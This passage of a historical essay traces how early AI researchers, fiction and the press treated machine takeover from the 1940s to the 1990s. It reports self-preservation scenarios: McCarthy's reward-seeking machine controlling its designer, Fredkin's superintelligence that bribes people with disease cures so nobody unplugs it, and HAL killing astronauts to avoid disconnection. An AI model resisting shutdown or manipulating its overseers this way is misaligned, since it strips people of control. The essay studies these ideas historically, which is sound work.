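Powell calls the participants' claim that it was too early "disingenuous", and connects it partly to a threat to their funding. The British government's research council had asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research in Britain. Lighthill recommended moving money from building robots to biomedical and industrial uses, and was especially critical of Michie's work. He submitted the review in 1972, and it became public the next year. In April 1971 Michie had described the conference only in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image and military dangers.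 By the time the conference met, its terms of reference covered good applications as well as bad ones, and Green's report gave the two about equal space.

This explanation is plausible for Michie. His laboratory was in danger, which gave him good reason to want a list of benefits, although Powell says only that this "might have" influenced him, and any fair review of a technology would include benefits. The explanation is less plausible for the others. Lighthill had no say over McCarthy's funding at Stanford, or over Xerox and IBM. In April, McCarthy had also given reasons for waiting that did not depend on money. Someone can also reasonably and sincerely think that it is worth listing risks now but too early to choose a policy. The weakness in the group's position was that they agreed to wait without saying what would lead them to stop waiting.

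Michie did not want to wait. He asked for £4,000 to study the question for two more years, although Balfour warned that there "seemed rather little support" among the others. He tried to organise a second conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. He raised the subject at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977 and proposed a course for Edinburgh undergraduates. By then he corresponded about it mainly with Balfour, the banker. No other participant is known to have worked as hard on it, though Michie was interested in all kinds of social effects, not only takeover.

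### McCarthy's letter, step by step

In a letter to Michie dated 21 April 1972, McCarthy used eleven numbered points to set out the position he planned to take at Serbelloni. He had named the field, organised the Dartmouth workshop and founded Stanford's AI laboratory, so his views carried unusual weight. The letter was private, so he was less likely to be posing for the public.

He first said it was probably possible to make programs "more intelligent than humans in every way". He would not predict when, because fundamental discoveries were missing, perhaps ones that needed a Newton or an Einstein. It might take five hundred years or "only five years". He then rejected the science-fiction picture of robots and people as equal partners, because a machine as intelligent as a person would become much more intelligent "with just the next generation computer".

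This last point is the corollary that Bostrom thought the pioneers had failed to grasp. McCarthy's version is simpler than Good's because it needs only faster hardware, not a machine that can redesign itself. It assumes that more computing power brings more intelligence, and he gave no evidence for that. But he clearly expected AI to move far beyond human level soon after reaching it.

McCarthy thought it unlikely, though, that such machines would develop human-like goals of freedom or power, because somebody would have to deliberately give them the complexity of human motivation. He thought it would be "easier and better" to have them tell us how to achieve our goals within constraints. Like Samuel's similar reply to Wiener, this leaves open how to state every constraint that matters. It also does not address a machine that gains power because power helps it finish its task. McCarthy's best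 defence is that his machine would only give advice, which people could refuse to follow. But two years earlier, Good had imagined a machine that took control mainly by giving advice.

To act safely on a machine's advice, people have to know what will happen when they do. McCarthy was confident about this too. He expected adequate safeguards, and thought AI would help people understand the consequences of different policies much better than they did then. That is probably true of a machine we already know to be reliable, but it doesn't help us find out whether a machine is reliable, because we would be asking it to check its own advice. A second program might do the checking, and checking a plan is often easier than inventing one, but McCarthy did not suggest this.

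He then made a more original point, that much depended on whether people achieved AI by understanding intelligence and programming computers accordingly. He favoured that approach and thought it the most likely to succeed. The alternative, a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, "may be dangerous if done without precautions and understanding". For example, he wrote, a machine programmed to get its designer to press a reward button may do so more easily "by controlling him than by catering to his whims".

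That sentence undermines his earlier argument about goals. Nobody has given this machine a human-like desire for power. Its only aim is to have somebody press a button, and controlling the designer is an effective way to make that happen. Bostrom named this reasoning instrumental convergence forty years later. Neither Samuel nor Wiener raised it in their exchange. It is probably the closest of the early takeover arguments to the modern one.

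McCarthy did not think the problem was urgent, because efforts to build self-improving systems were "too primitive to be dangerous", and in 1972 he was right. His longer-term reassurance, that researchers would probably reach AI through understanding, turned out to be weak. As Powell notes, they later largely abandoned the symbolic methods of the 1970s for neural networks, which learn from examples and whose inner workings even their designers only partly understand. The field ended up much closer to the route McCarthy had called dangerous than to the one he thought would keep us safe, though this doesn't prove that neural networks will seize control.

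He concluded that policy on AI of human level or above "can wait till we know more about it". He argued that when people understood AI well enough to build it, they would know much more about what different policies would do. He added that once they had an intelligent system, one of the first things they could ask it was how to use it.

McCarthy's first reason is strong only if understanding comes before building. On the alternative route he had just described, people would have the machine without the understanding. Even on his preferred route there might not be much time to think, because he expected a machine of human intelligence to be far beyond us by the next generation of computers. His second reason requires us to trust the system before we have decided whether to trust it, and it also matters who gets to ask it. Still, a detailed policy written in 1972 would probably have been useless,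 because nobody knew what kind of machine it would have to govern. McCarthy's arguments for waiting are much stronger for rules than for research into control, and he did not separate the two.

Other parts of the letter show that takeover was not his main concern. He thought the "largest unknown" was how AI would affect human motivation once people had complete knowledge of the universe and power limited only by physical law. He wondered whether they would still want to occupy the galaxy. He considered the objection that science done by machine would be like reaching a mountaintop by helicopter, and answered that humanity had too many urgent problems to refuse the help. In the near future, he expected home computer terminals to change society more than early AI would.

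A year later McCarthy returned to the question of control in *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a memorandum about government support for AI. He put it second in a list of six points, ahead of the difficulty of the science. He wrote that people could prevent AI from "getting out of hand" if they wanted to. He argued that nobody would gain from building an uncontrollable AI, even in a conflict, so in this respect AI was less dangerous than nuclear or biological technology. He thought the main danger was that "the bad guys" might use it successfully. In his view, little could or should be done yet, because the technology for controlling AI had to be based on a better understanding of intelligence.

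The argument is weak because a disaster can happen even if nobody has a motive to cause it. Nobody gains when a factory explodes, but it happens because owners cut corners or misjudge what they are handling. Rivals in a race may each accept a small chance of losing control rather than let the other side win, and the Serbelloni group had listed such a competition among its risks. Still, McCarthy raised the problem without being obliged to, in a paper meant to inform military research funding. He thought takeover was preventable and said what kind of work would eventually address it, but left that work to later researchers.

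### Minsky's warnings and Fredkin's isolation

Minsky, who led AI research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more willing than McCarthy to raise the subject in public. He wrote in *Scientific American* in 1966 that it was unreasonable to think machines could become nearly as intelligent as people "and then stop". *The Mind of the Machine*, an essay on the future of computing, quotes the passage. He added that living alongside intellectually superior beings would change human life utterly, even if people kept "some sort of control" over them, and he did not take it for granted that people would want to. He did not say whether he expected people to keep control. Still, one of the best-known people in the field had publicly acknowledged that humans might lose it, six years before Serbelloni.

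The most famous quotations of the period came from Minsky. Darrach (1970), writing in *Life* about a mobile robot called Shaky, reported that Minsky had told him "with quiet certitude" that human-level machines would arrive in three to eight years. *Marvin Minsky*, an online collection of quotations, credits him with saying in the same article that once computers got control we might never get it back, and "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

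The forecast and the remark about pets that *Life* attributed to Minsky may not be accurate. He later insisted that the magazine had misquoted him, particularly about the forecast, and a journalist writing for a mass audience had an incentive to prefer a striking version. However, the remark about pets does not depend on the disputed dates, and it goes only a little further than Minsky's own 1966 article. That article is better evidence that he thought loss of control was possible, and *Life* adds little to it except more vivid wording.

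Minsky also said that the risk was worth somebody's time. Pamela McCorduck, who knew many of the pioneers, quoted him in her 1979 history of the field, *Machines Who Think*. Responding to people who thought researchers should work on poverty and famine instead of AI, he said that a certain number of people should be worrying about whether AI would be "a huge disaster some day" or one of the best events in the universe. He said that someone who prepared now might be the only person able to help when the disaster came decades later. This argument was convenient for him, since it justified doing AI research as well as worrying about it. But it puts him at the third degree, thinking takeover or some comparable disaster likely enough to matter.

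Fredkin, a colleague of Minsky's at MIT, went furthest. He told McCorduck that there would eventually be artificial intelligences with independent goals "no matter what we do", though he allowed that there might be some way to postpone or even avoid it. He thought it would be very hard to keep a machine as a slave if it were a million times smarter than its owner. In the few seconds it takes to ask two such machines a question, one could say more to the other than all the people who ever lived have said, so the machines would have little reason to talk to us. He thought pulling the plug would not work either, because a machine that clever could make sure nobody wanted to, for instance by handing out the cure for a disease or two.

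Most of this resembles Good's view, but Fredkin added a point about who might build the machine. He reckoned that a five-dollar computer was now better than one that had cost five million dollars twenty years earlier. If prices kept falling, a paper boy could eventually buy enough hardware to develop AI alone, and no government could license every computer. He concluded that AI development could not be stopped and that "someone, somewhere, will" do it. He also attacked McCarthy's plan to ask the machine what to do, because it assumed that the good guys would have the machine first. He proposed to keep working on AI in a way that was best for society as a whole, though he admitted that the tools for protecting society were the same ones that threatened it.

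He underestimated the scale of the effort. The leading AI systems were built by companies with enormous budgets, not by a boy with money from a paper round. But he also imagined a rapid change that would give sudden power to the first laboratory to get there, perhaps "the Stanford AI lab", and some company founders later feared something close to this.

Fredkin complained, "I can't persuade anyone else in the field to worry this way." He said his colleagues became annoyed when he mentioned it. Some told him that he was right but that it would be "a great disservice to the world" to talk about it. Others told him to wait until artificial intelligence was more obviously on its way, but he thought that by then it would be too late.

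This is one man's account, and people who feel ignored tend to exaggerate how alone they are. Minsky worked at the same university and agreed with much of what Fredkin said. If Fredkin's complaint is accurate, though, it would help explain Michie's poll. A researcher could tick "substantial" on an anonymous form and still refuse to discuss the matter at work. If some of Fredkin's colleagues did think he was right but should keep quiet, then some researchers believed in the risk without saying so publicly, and a count of published warnings underestimates how many did.

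### Weizenbaum's different worry

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, did more than any other pioneer to bring the ethics of AI into public debate, but he was not worried about takeover. He had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. In the 1972 essay that Michie circulated at Serbelloni, he criticised writers who relied on computer scientists to protect everyone else from computers. According to Powell, Weizenbaum wanted people to pay attention to the side effects of computers, especially their effect on "man's image of himself", and asked for "human answers" to human questions.

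In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum went further and mocked the profession as an "artificial intelligentsia". His central claim was that people should not hand certain decisions to computers, however good the computers became. Takeover could make the danger worse, but his objection would apply even to perfectly obedient machines. For example, a judge who lets such a machine pass sentence has still given up something that matters.

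Other AI researchers criticized Weizenbaum fiercely. McCarthy wrote a critical review. Michie, who had recommended Weizenbaum's earlier essay to his own conference, accused him of "demagogy" and wrote that reason and technology were on balance forces for good. Powell cites a historian who describes Weizenbaum as "lonely" in the research community. Powell also argues that Weizenbaum's views overlapped with those of the Serbelloni group more than either side admitted. Both sides feared programs that nobody could understand, for example, but they disagreed about whether research should go on regardless.

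Weizenbaum sacrificed his colleagues' goodwill for his views, but his worry was different from takeover. Unless the two worries are treated as one, his sacrifice is not evidence that takeover was taken seriously. His case may also have made takeover harder to raise. After 1976, a researcher who talked about the dangers of AI risked sounding like an enemy of the field. Fredkin was careful to say that what Weizenbaum wanted was impossible and would mean "bringing time to a halt".

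### How much of Bostrom's charge survives?

Minsky and McCarthy, the two people who did most to organise the field, both looked beyond human-level machines, so the claim that the pioneers failed to do so is wrong about them. Minsky denied in print that machines would stop near our level, and McCarthy explained in one sentence why they would not. It is harder to say whether the claim holds for other researchers, because Michie's question did not cover how intelligent the machines would be.

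Bostrom's phrase "no lip service" is also too strong. Minsky's article was at least lip service, and so was his remark about pets, if he made it. McCarthy gave the subject serious thought, including an argument better than most published ones, but mainly in a letter and a memorandum that few people would have seen. The phrase doesn't fit him because Bostrom assumed that public acknowledgement would come more easily than thought, as it usually does. Bostrom's endnote rightly lists Wiener, Good, Fredkin and Minsky as exceptions, but McCarthy belongs there too, and the poll suggests that at least ten or so others do, unless very few people answered the question.

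Powell lists ten official participants in the Dartmouth workshop. At least three of them had considered whether machines might escape human control. Samuel rejected the idea, McCarthy thought it preventable, and Minsky left the question open. Three of ten is too many to be a few eccentrics on the edge of the field, though it is not a consensus.

Most of the leading figures had heard of AI takeover, and many thought it possible. Minsky and Fredkin thought it likely enough to matter, and so did perhaps half of those who answered Michie's question, although "substantial" on a questionnaire is weak evidence of that. Almost nobody acted on it. Michie worked for years on the social effects of AI in general, but he could not persuade his colleagues to meet a second time. No one is known to have slowed a project, turned down a grant or put a student to work on control because of the risk of takeover.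 Bostrom's complaint is most accurate as a description of what the pioneers did. A few had good arguments for the idea, but they worked much as they would have if it had never occurred to them.

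## What did the press and the public hear before 2014?

Researchers discussed takeover mostly in letters, questionnaires and interviews. The public encountered the idea far more often, in plays, magazines and films. Writers had told stories about it since 1920, and newspapers had covered "thinking" machines since 1946. But these stories and articles usually didn't describe the danger Wiener had warned fellow scientists about.

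### Rebellion and obedience

In most stories about machine takeover, the machines rebel because they come to want something for themselves, usually freedom. In a few, they cause harm by doing the job people gave them. Wiener's bottle factory is an example of this second kind of harm. The difference matters because the usual reassurance, that a machine has no will of its own, addresses only the fear of rebellion.

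The Czech writer Karel Čapek set the pattern for stories of robot rebellion in *R.U.R.*, a play published in 1920 and first staged in Prague in January 1921. It introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial people made of something like flesh. A company sells them in vast numbers as workers and soldiers, and humans stop working and stop having children. Butler had imagined much the same dependence, but Čapek's robots also kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. They become dangerous only after one of the company's scientists makes some of them more like people. McCarthy could fairly have answered this play with his view that machines would not seek power unless somebody deliberately gave them human motives.

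In "With Folded Hands", a story that the American writer Jack Williamson published in 1947, machines follow one rule, to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over driving and cooking, forbid anything risky, and operate on the brains of people who are still unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. The machines never stop serving, and they defend their position because people would come to harm without them. This is in effect what Bostrom named instrumental convergence 65 years later.

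*Colossus*, a 1966 novel by the British writer D. F. Jones, gave a reason why a computer might be built without an off switch. The American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles and seals it off from interference, since a human operator might panic or turn traitor. The computer discovers a Soviet counterpart and demands a link to it. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus ends up ruling the world in the name of preventing war, which is roughly what it was built to do.

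Good and Minsky both advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), the best-known of these works among researchers. HAL, the computer that runs a spaceship, kills most of the crew, turning on the last two waking astronauts after learning that they may disconnect it. In the film, HAL tells the survivor that the mission is too important to put at risk. Arthur C. Clarke's novel of the same name explains more fully that HAL had orders both to report accurately and to conceal the purpose of the voyage. In both versions HAL is closer to Williamson's machines than to Čapek's, but a viewer could easily conclude that the computer had gone mad.

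James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984) added the most to the vocabulary of AI takeover, though it added the least to the argument. A soldier from the future explains in a few lines that Skynet, a defence network, became intelligent, judged all people to be a threat and started a nuclear war. A computer built to identify threats could conclude that everyone is one by interpreting its task too broadly. The film does not explore this idea and focuses instead on a robot assassin.

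### "Electronic brains" in the newspapers

The US Army unveiled ENIAC, an electronic computer built to calculate artillery tables, at the University of Pennsylvania on 14 February 1946. Reporters watched it add 5,000 numbers in one second, then calculate in 20 seconds the path of a shell that would have taken 30 seconds to land. In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) sorted the nouns, adjectives and verbs in the headlines of 43 newspaper articles and five journal articles from 1946 and 1947. Newspapers called the machine a brain, a robot, a wizard and a "mechanical Einstein", and the *New York Post* wrote that it "Won't Mind the Baby - Yet".

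The headlines express much more awe than fear, and none of those Martin reprinted describes ENIAC taking control of anything. The *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" but went on to admire how few mistakes it made. Later in the 1940s, some newspapers did warn of a monster in control, the line Turing may have been mocking, but that wasn't the main story.

Martin argued that this coverage shaped how people saw computers for decades. She noted that the published photographs showed small human figures inside a room full of switches, apparently serving the machine, much as in Fritz Lang's 1927 film *Metropolis*. The argument is reasonable, but the articles she studied came from the papers of one court case, and she looked mostly at their headlines. She also had no measure of how readers in 1946 interpreted the coverage.

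The people who built the machines immediately objected to comparisons with human thought. The War Department cautioned that ENIAC did not replace "original, creative, human thinking", and its co-inventor John Mauchly made a point of telling reporters the same. When *The Times* of London called ENIAC an electronic brain, the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested it, wrote in to complain. The paper printed his letter under a heading that included "No Substitute for Thought", but British newspapers continued to call computers brains.

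IEEE Spectrum is more critical of the engineers, saying they presented ENIAC as an autonomous, intelligent machine, which suited a military keen to show off its power, and kept the six women who operated it out of sight. The two accounts are compatible, since Mauchly could honestly deny that the machine thought while the demonstration hid the people who had done the thinking. The Army and the university also wanted money for a successor, so they had a reason to impress the public as well as to correct its view of the machine.

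Once companies began selling computers to offices, they had a commercial reason to calm people down. An article from Penn State describes research by a scholar named Yood on cartoons of the period. In one, an angry boss tells an employee that the firm doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. The business-machine industry responded with a full-scale public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to counter the fear of losing jobs. The reassurance that best suited the campaign, that a computer does only what people tell it to do, also addressed worries about disobedient machines.

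By 1970 that reassurance had become the respectable opinion. In his *Life* article about the robot Shaky, Darrach complained of the "soothing conventional view" that a computer was only a glorified abacus. A hobbyists' magazine, *Creative Computing* (1977), included in a list of myths about computers the idea that a computer was an "obedient intellectual slave" that could do nothing beyond its instructions. The writer thought this myth was especially persistent, and damaging because it limited how people thought about computers.

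### *Fortune* asks whether the computer will outwit man

In October 1964 the business magazine *Fortune* published a long article on the question, *Will the computer outwit man?* It shows what a well-informed reader outside the field could learn, and how an expert could reassure that reader. Burck (1964) began with the old fear that human inventions might "overwhelm and even destroy man himself". He cited the sorcerer's apprentice, Frankenstein's monster and the androids in science-fiction magazines, and wrote that the computer had given such fears a new reality.

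Burck then divided the current fears into three. Columnists worried that computers would cause intolerable unemployment, a fear he dismissed. Other people feared that computers would become intelligent enough to push most of humanity into a humiliating, inferior role. The third fear was that the computer's neat answers would tempt people to give up important decisions, including moral ones. He thought this last fear would no longer matter if computers ever surpassed human brainpower in general, because their judgments would then be superior too.

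That inference is too quick, because a machine with superior judgment may still pursue the wrong goal. Wiener had warned of this less than five years earlier, but Burck did not mention him.

Burck turned to Samuel, whose checkers program now beat him consistently, for an answer to the fear of being outwitted. Samuel expected people to write programs that would let machines modify their own rules, program other machines, and even design and build more powerful ones. This is most of what Good meant by an intelligence explosion, and it appeared in a business magazine a year before Good's paper. Samuel was not worried, because he thought people would first have to show a machine how to do these things. That would require people to understand still more, he reasoned, so they would "necessarily be on top".

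Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain, which might act independently of people. Researchers had already built "self-learning" machines such as the Perceptron, which learned to recognise letters and numbers by strengthening its own connections. But Samuel thought too little was known about the brain's wiring to make a reasonable copy. He put the odds at about the same as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

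Burck added that duplicating the brain would cost more than a billion billion dollars, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. But by his own figures of about 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, the cells would cost $500 million and the connections about $10 billion. That total is around a hundred million times smaller than the one he printed, and less than the United States spent on sending people to the Moon. Samuel's point about wiring did not depend on Burck's estimate. Later researchers got around the wiring problem by letting large networks learn their own connections, as the Perceptron already did on a small scale, instead of copying the brain's.

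The sharpest warning in the article came from Ulric Neisser, a psychologist who worked on pattern recognition. He told Burck that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people, but that a computer pursues only the problem assigned to it, whereas human activity serves many motives at once. He said this difference did not matter in technical work but mattered a great deal in military, moral and government decisions. David L. Johnson and Arthur L. Kobler had made a similar case in *Science*. They gave the example of a computer that routes a highway by physical factors alone, with no regard for the ugliness it might create, and they worried that military systems would react too fast for the officers nominally in charge.

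Neisser, Johnson and Kobler described obedient machines that do harm, and none of them expected the machines to end up in control. Burck agreed that only fools would ignore their warnings, but said they made a "one-sided case" that assumed people would take the worst possible course. He thought the warnings themselves were evidence that people would heed them. He also expected competition to help, since a company that surrendered its judgment to a computer would be vulnerable to smarter rivals.

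Burck's argument about competition holds only while people are better at the decisions that matter, as they clearly were in 1964. In the case raised in his headline, where a computer's decisions are faster and usually better, the company that insists on human judgment is the one that loses.

Kahn (2024), in *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI*, read Burck's article as a warning to businesses not to hand decisions over to machines. He supported this reading with the sentence about smart competitors, which in 1964 was part of the case for not worrying. He also presented the line about machines tempting people to give up moral decisions as Burck's own broader point, but Burck had listed it as a fear to examine. As with the quotations from Good, a short, accurate quotation from an old text can make its author seem more alarmed than he was.

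Other magazines raised the subject in the same period. U.S. News & World Report (1964) asked an interviewee whether machines might learn more than man. In Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, nearly all the experts expected computers to achieve a "close symbiosis with man", and one physicist predicted that people would come to laugh at the idea of a machine with humanlike intelligence. A regular reader of these magazines would have read that machines might surpass people, and that several experts saw little to fear.

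### What the public told pollsters

Robert S. Lee, a sociologist who studied public attitudes for IBM, found a kind of unease that the columnists had largely missed. In May 1963 he surveyed a cross-section of 3,000 Americans about computers through personal interviews, and he published the full results in 1970. Few respondents had ever seen a computer, so most of what they knew came from newspapers and television.

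He found two separate attitudes. The dominant one was that the computer is a beneficial tool, useful in business, science and space flight. The other was awe, mixed with discomfort, at a machine that thinks. Martin lists some of the statements that went with it:

- computers can think like a human being thinks;
- they make you feel that machines can be smarter than people;
- there is no limit to what they can do;
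- they are strange and frightening;
- they are so amazing that they stagger the imagination.

Lee described the two attitudes as completely independent, so a person could be enthusiastic about what computers would do for medicine and also find them frightening. A single question about whether computers were good or bad would not have shown this.

Lee found that the unease came less from worry about jobs than from the idea that a machine could do what people had thought only a human mind could do, which made them feel inferior. Turing had predicted this humiliation in 1951. The finding calls for some caution, because Lee worked for IBM, which would have been pleased to learn that automation was not the main worry. But he had little to gain by reporting that the public found his employer's products uncanny. He thought the idea of an autonomous superbrain was a misconception, and admitted that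 the industry's own enthusiasm might have encouraged it.

None of this is belief in takeover, because someone can agree that a machine is smarter than people without supposing that it will ever be in charge. The early poll that came closest to asking about takeover was a survey of 1,030 people commissioned by the Canadian government in June 1971. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports that 28% agreed that computers "will take over our personal lives" and 60% disagreed.

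Most of the 28% who expected computers to take over their lives were probably thinking of bills, records and bureaucracy, which is closer to the dependence Butler described than to Skynet. Only 14% agreed that computers can think the way humans can, so at least half of the 28% did not agree. Only 7% thought computers more intelligent than the average person. The researchers interpreted the fear of being taken over as a fear of becoming a number and losing individual control. Consistent with that interpretation, 62% agreed that computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers, and 71% expected computers to cause unemployment.

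Later pollsters asked about more immediate harms. In *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society*, Ahl (1976) posed the question "Slave or dictator?" about the computer, but the threats he asked his 843 respondents about were lost jobs, interference in elections, dehumanisation and isolation. A national poll by Louis Harris, reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers*, found that 60% of Americans thought computers had improved the quality of life and that slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy.

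None of these polls asked whether machines might take control of human affairs. A 2016 review of public opinion still described polls about AI as recent, and the earliest one it cited came from 2015. Nobody knows what share of the public believed in takeover before 2015. Lee's results show that many people already believed in a machine that thinks, which takeover requires, but we can only guess whether they also believed in takeover.

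### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

Newspaper coverage is easier to measure than public belief. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which includes the review that described polls as recent, Ethan Fast of Stanford and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft analysed how *The New York Times* wrote about AI. They started with every article the newspaper published from January 1986 to May 2016, more than three million in all. They pulled out the paragraphs that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and kept just over 8,000. Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic it was, and ticked any hopes or fears it expressed from a fixed list.

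One item on the list was "loss of control", which Fast and Horvitz defined as humans losing control of powerful AI systems, "e.g., Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". (*Ex Machina* is a 2015 film in which a robot manipulates a man into letting it escape.) A paragraph counted if at least one of the three workers ticked the box. This rule catches nearly all the relevant paragraphs, but also some false alarms. When the researchers checked it on a different fear, military uses of AI, about four in five of the paragraphs it caught did express that fear.

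The share of articles about AI that mentioned a fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. The number of such articles rose by more than the share did, because coverage of AI as a whole grew rapidly from late 2009, after falling to its lowest point in 1995. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones throughout, by two or three to one.

But the workers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, fewer than eight a year. Even if each mention came from a different article, that is about one article in every 13,000. Someone who read the paper regularly from 1986 could have gone months without seeing the subject. Some articles about takeover may have been counted under a separate heading, for a "singularity" that harms humanity, so 231 is probably an undercount, though perhaps not a large one.

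The tripling also includes 2014, 2015 and part of 2016, when warnings from famous people were in the news. One example Fast and Horvitz quoted is a 2015 article about the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. An earlier example dates from 2009, when computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control, so the rise began before the celebrity warnings. It is hard to tell how much of the rise came before 2014, because the percentage is based on so few articles.

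For the years before 1986, the search covered only short abstracts of articles. Between 1956 and 1986, 247 abstracts mentioned robots and 40 mentioned AI. The first AI mention came in 1977. In the 1950s, the "robots" were mostly guided missiles. Worries about jobs, and a report of a factory worker killed by a robot arm, appeared in the early 1980s. Abstracts leave out most of an article, but this is still very thin coverage for a period when Minsky was telling magazines that machines would overtake us.

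To study the public as well as one newspaper, Fast and Horvitz trained a program on their labelled paragraphs to recognise the same fear in posts on Reddit, a large online forum. The fear followed a similar trend there from 2010 to 2015. But Reddit's users were unusually interested in technology, and many presumably read the same news.

### Did fiction spread the idea or discredit it?

Fiction made the idea familiar. Burck introduced it to business readers in 1964 with a list of stories, and Fast and Horvitz could define it for online workers in 2016 by naming two films. Lee thought people were uneasy about a kind of "science-fiction machine". *The Electronic B.R.A.I.N*, a study of computers in film and television, describes the electronic brain as the successor to the robot on screen, at a time when most people had only the vaguest idea of how computers worked. Much of what those people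 imagined about computers came from stories.

Films made AI takeover a familiar idea, but they did not make it a serious public question. *The New York Times* linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, when its overall coverage of AI was falling and few articles mentioned losing control. That fear grew later, as AI improved and scientists began to discuss the danger in public. If films had been enough to cause the increase, it should have come soon after *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) or *The Terminator* (1984).

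The claim that fiction made takeover easy to dismiss is harder to test, because no early survey asked people whether stories had made them more sceptical. A few cases suggest it did. Burck called the pages of science-fiction magazines "bombastic" and then let Samuel reassure his readers. McCarthy began his letter to Michie by rejecting the robots of science fiction. Lee used the phrase "science-fiction machine" for a belief he considered false. Yet each of them had other grounds for doubt. Samuel had a theory about programming, and McCarthy, despite his contempt for the stories, made a serious argument about takeover in the same letter.

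Fiction probably did more harm by making rebellion the standard version of the idea. Critics could reply that computers have no desires, which was true of the computers of the time. That reply did not work against Williamson's machines or Wiener's bottle factory, but most people pictured neither of these when they heard that machines might take over. A sceptic could therefore refute the familiar version and reasonably believe he had dealt with the whole subject.

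## Why did AI researchers set the question aside, and who kept it alive?

Michie's last attempt at a second conference failed in 1976. The next meeting of leading AI researchers to discuss whether machines might escape human control seems to have been in February 2009. In those 33 years, AI grew into a large industry, shrank and recovered, while mainly novelists, futurists and members of a few mailing lists kept the idea of takeover alive.

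There are several possible explanations for the field's silence:

- human-level AI looked remote after the early forecasts failed;
- funding was fragile, and speculation cost researchers credibility;
- critics attacked AI for promising too much, so researchers got used to answering that charge and not others;
- the problem did not seem to need any work until machines were closer;
- nobody had worked out the arguments well enough to persuade a sceptic.

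More than one of these explanations may be true, but they imply different things about what researchers believed. A researcher who kept quiet to protect a grant may have been worried all along, while one who thought human-level AI was a century away probably was not, and might have raised the subject unprompted once machines improved.

### Did human-level AI look too remote?

The early forecasts had failed. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility. A search for published forecasts found only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI researcher David Waltz. The boom of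 the 1980s did little to change this because it centered on expert systems, which reproduced a specialist's decisions in one narrow area. By 1988 the AI industry was worth billions of dollars, but hardly anyone in it was promising a machine as intelligent as a person.

Researchers do not seem to have set the question aside because they came to expect human-level machines later. Their views were already cautious when Michie surveyed them in 1972, with 42% expecting such machines to take more than fifty years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that the median answer was fifty years, whereas almost all later surveys have given thirty to forty. (Michie seems to have offered only five options, so some people who thought thirty-five may have rounded up.) Yet about half of those who answered his question on takeover saw at least a substantial risk, so thinking that the machines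 were distant did not stop researchers from believing in the danger when asked.

The distance of the threat better explains why nobody brought it up. A researcher in 1985 who thought takeover possible in 2040 had no particular reason to mention it that year. But Muehlhauser knew of no other expert survey on when human-level AI would arrive until 2005, so researchers may also have become more pessimistic about progress in the meantime.

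### Why a warning sounded like a boast

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, wrote in 1976 that the field had always been on the border of respectability, "and therefore on the border of crackpottery". In 1984 he moderated a panel where senior colleagues introduced the term "AI winter" for the collapse they feared would follow the boom. He wanted to prevent it "by disciplining ourselves and educating the public", but the winter came anyway. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, recalled in *Human Compatible* (2019) that his AI course had 25 students in 1990 and more than 900 when he wrote the book.

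Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher at Duke University, wrote in *Philosophy in the Face of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that these collapses taught researchers to avoid at all costs anything that looked like unsubstantiated hype. Many who worked on machine learning no longer wanted to be called AI researchers. This caution affected warnings as much as promises, because anyone who says that AI might take over is also saying that AI will work, and colleagues still embarrassed by the forecasts of the 1960s saw that as another extravagant claim.

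The field's critics reinforced the habit of setting the question aside. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in a 1965 report, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, that the methods of the time could not produce general intelligence, and Muehlhauser judged him largely right. Lighthill's review made a similar complaint about the field's results. John Searle's 1980 Chinese Room argument was about whether a program that handles symbols correctly understands anything. Conitzer wrote that an introductory AI course typically spends a little time on puzzles like Searle's and then moves on to technical material. A researcher could spend a career answering such critics, mostly by making modest claims, and never have to say what would follow if the critics were wrong. Weizenbaum was the main exception among the critics, but he was worried about something other than AI takeover.

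If researchers kept quiet to protect their reputations, some of them should have been more worried in private than in public. There is a little evidence of this. In the mid-2010s Russell reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public thought privately that the issue needed to be taken very seriously. But he was looking for allies, and they may have come to that view only recently. Concern for reputation also cannot explain why many researchers, when someone finally asked them, gave reasons for thinking the danger was small.

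### What the leading textbook told students

Russell used to wonder what the leading figures in AI would say if someone asked them, "What if you succeed?" He and Peter Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995), with a section titled "What If We Do Succeed?" It mentioned possible good and bad outcomes but, as Russell later admitted, reached no firm conclusions.

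In his slides for *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, Russell reused a passage that probably comes from this edition. It mentioned Fredkin and Moravec's suggestion that once people have created beings of higher intelligence, humanity's preservation "may seem less important". The only comment on this was "Something to think about, anyway."

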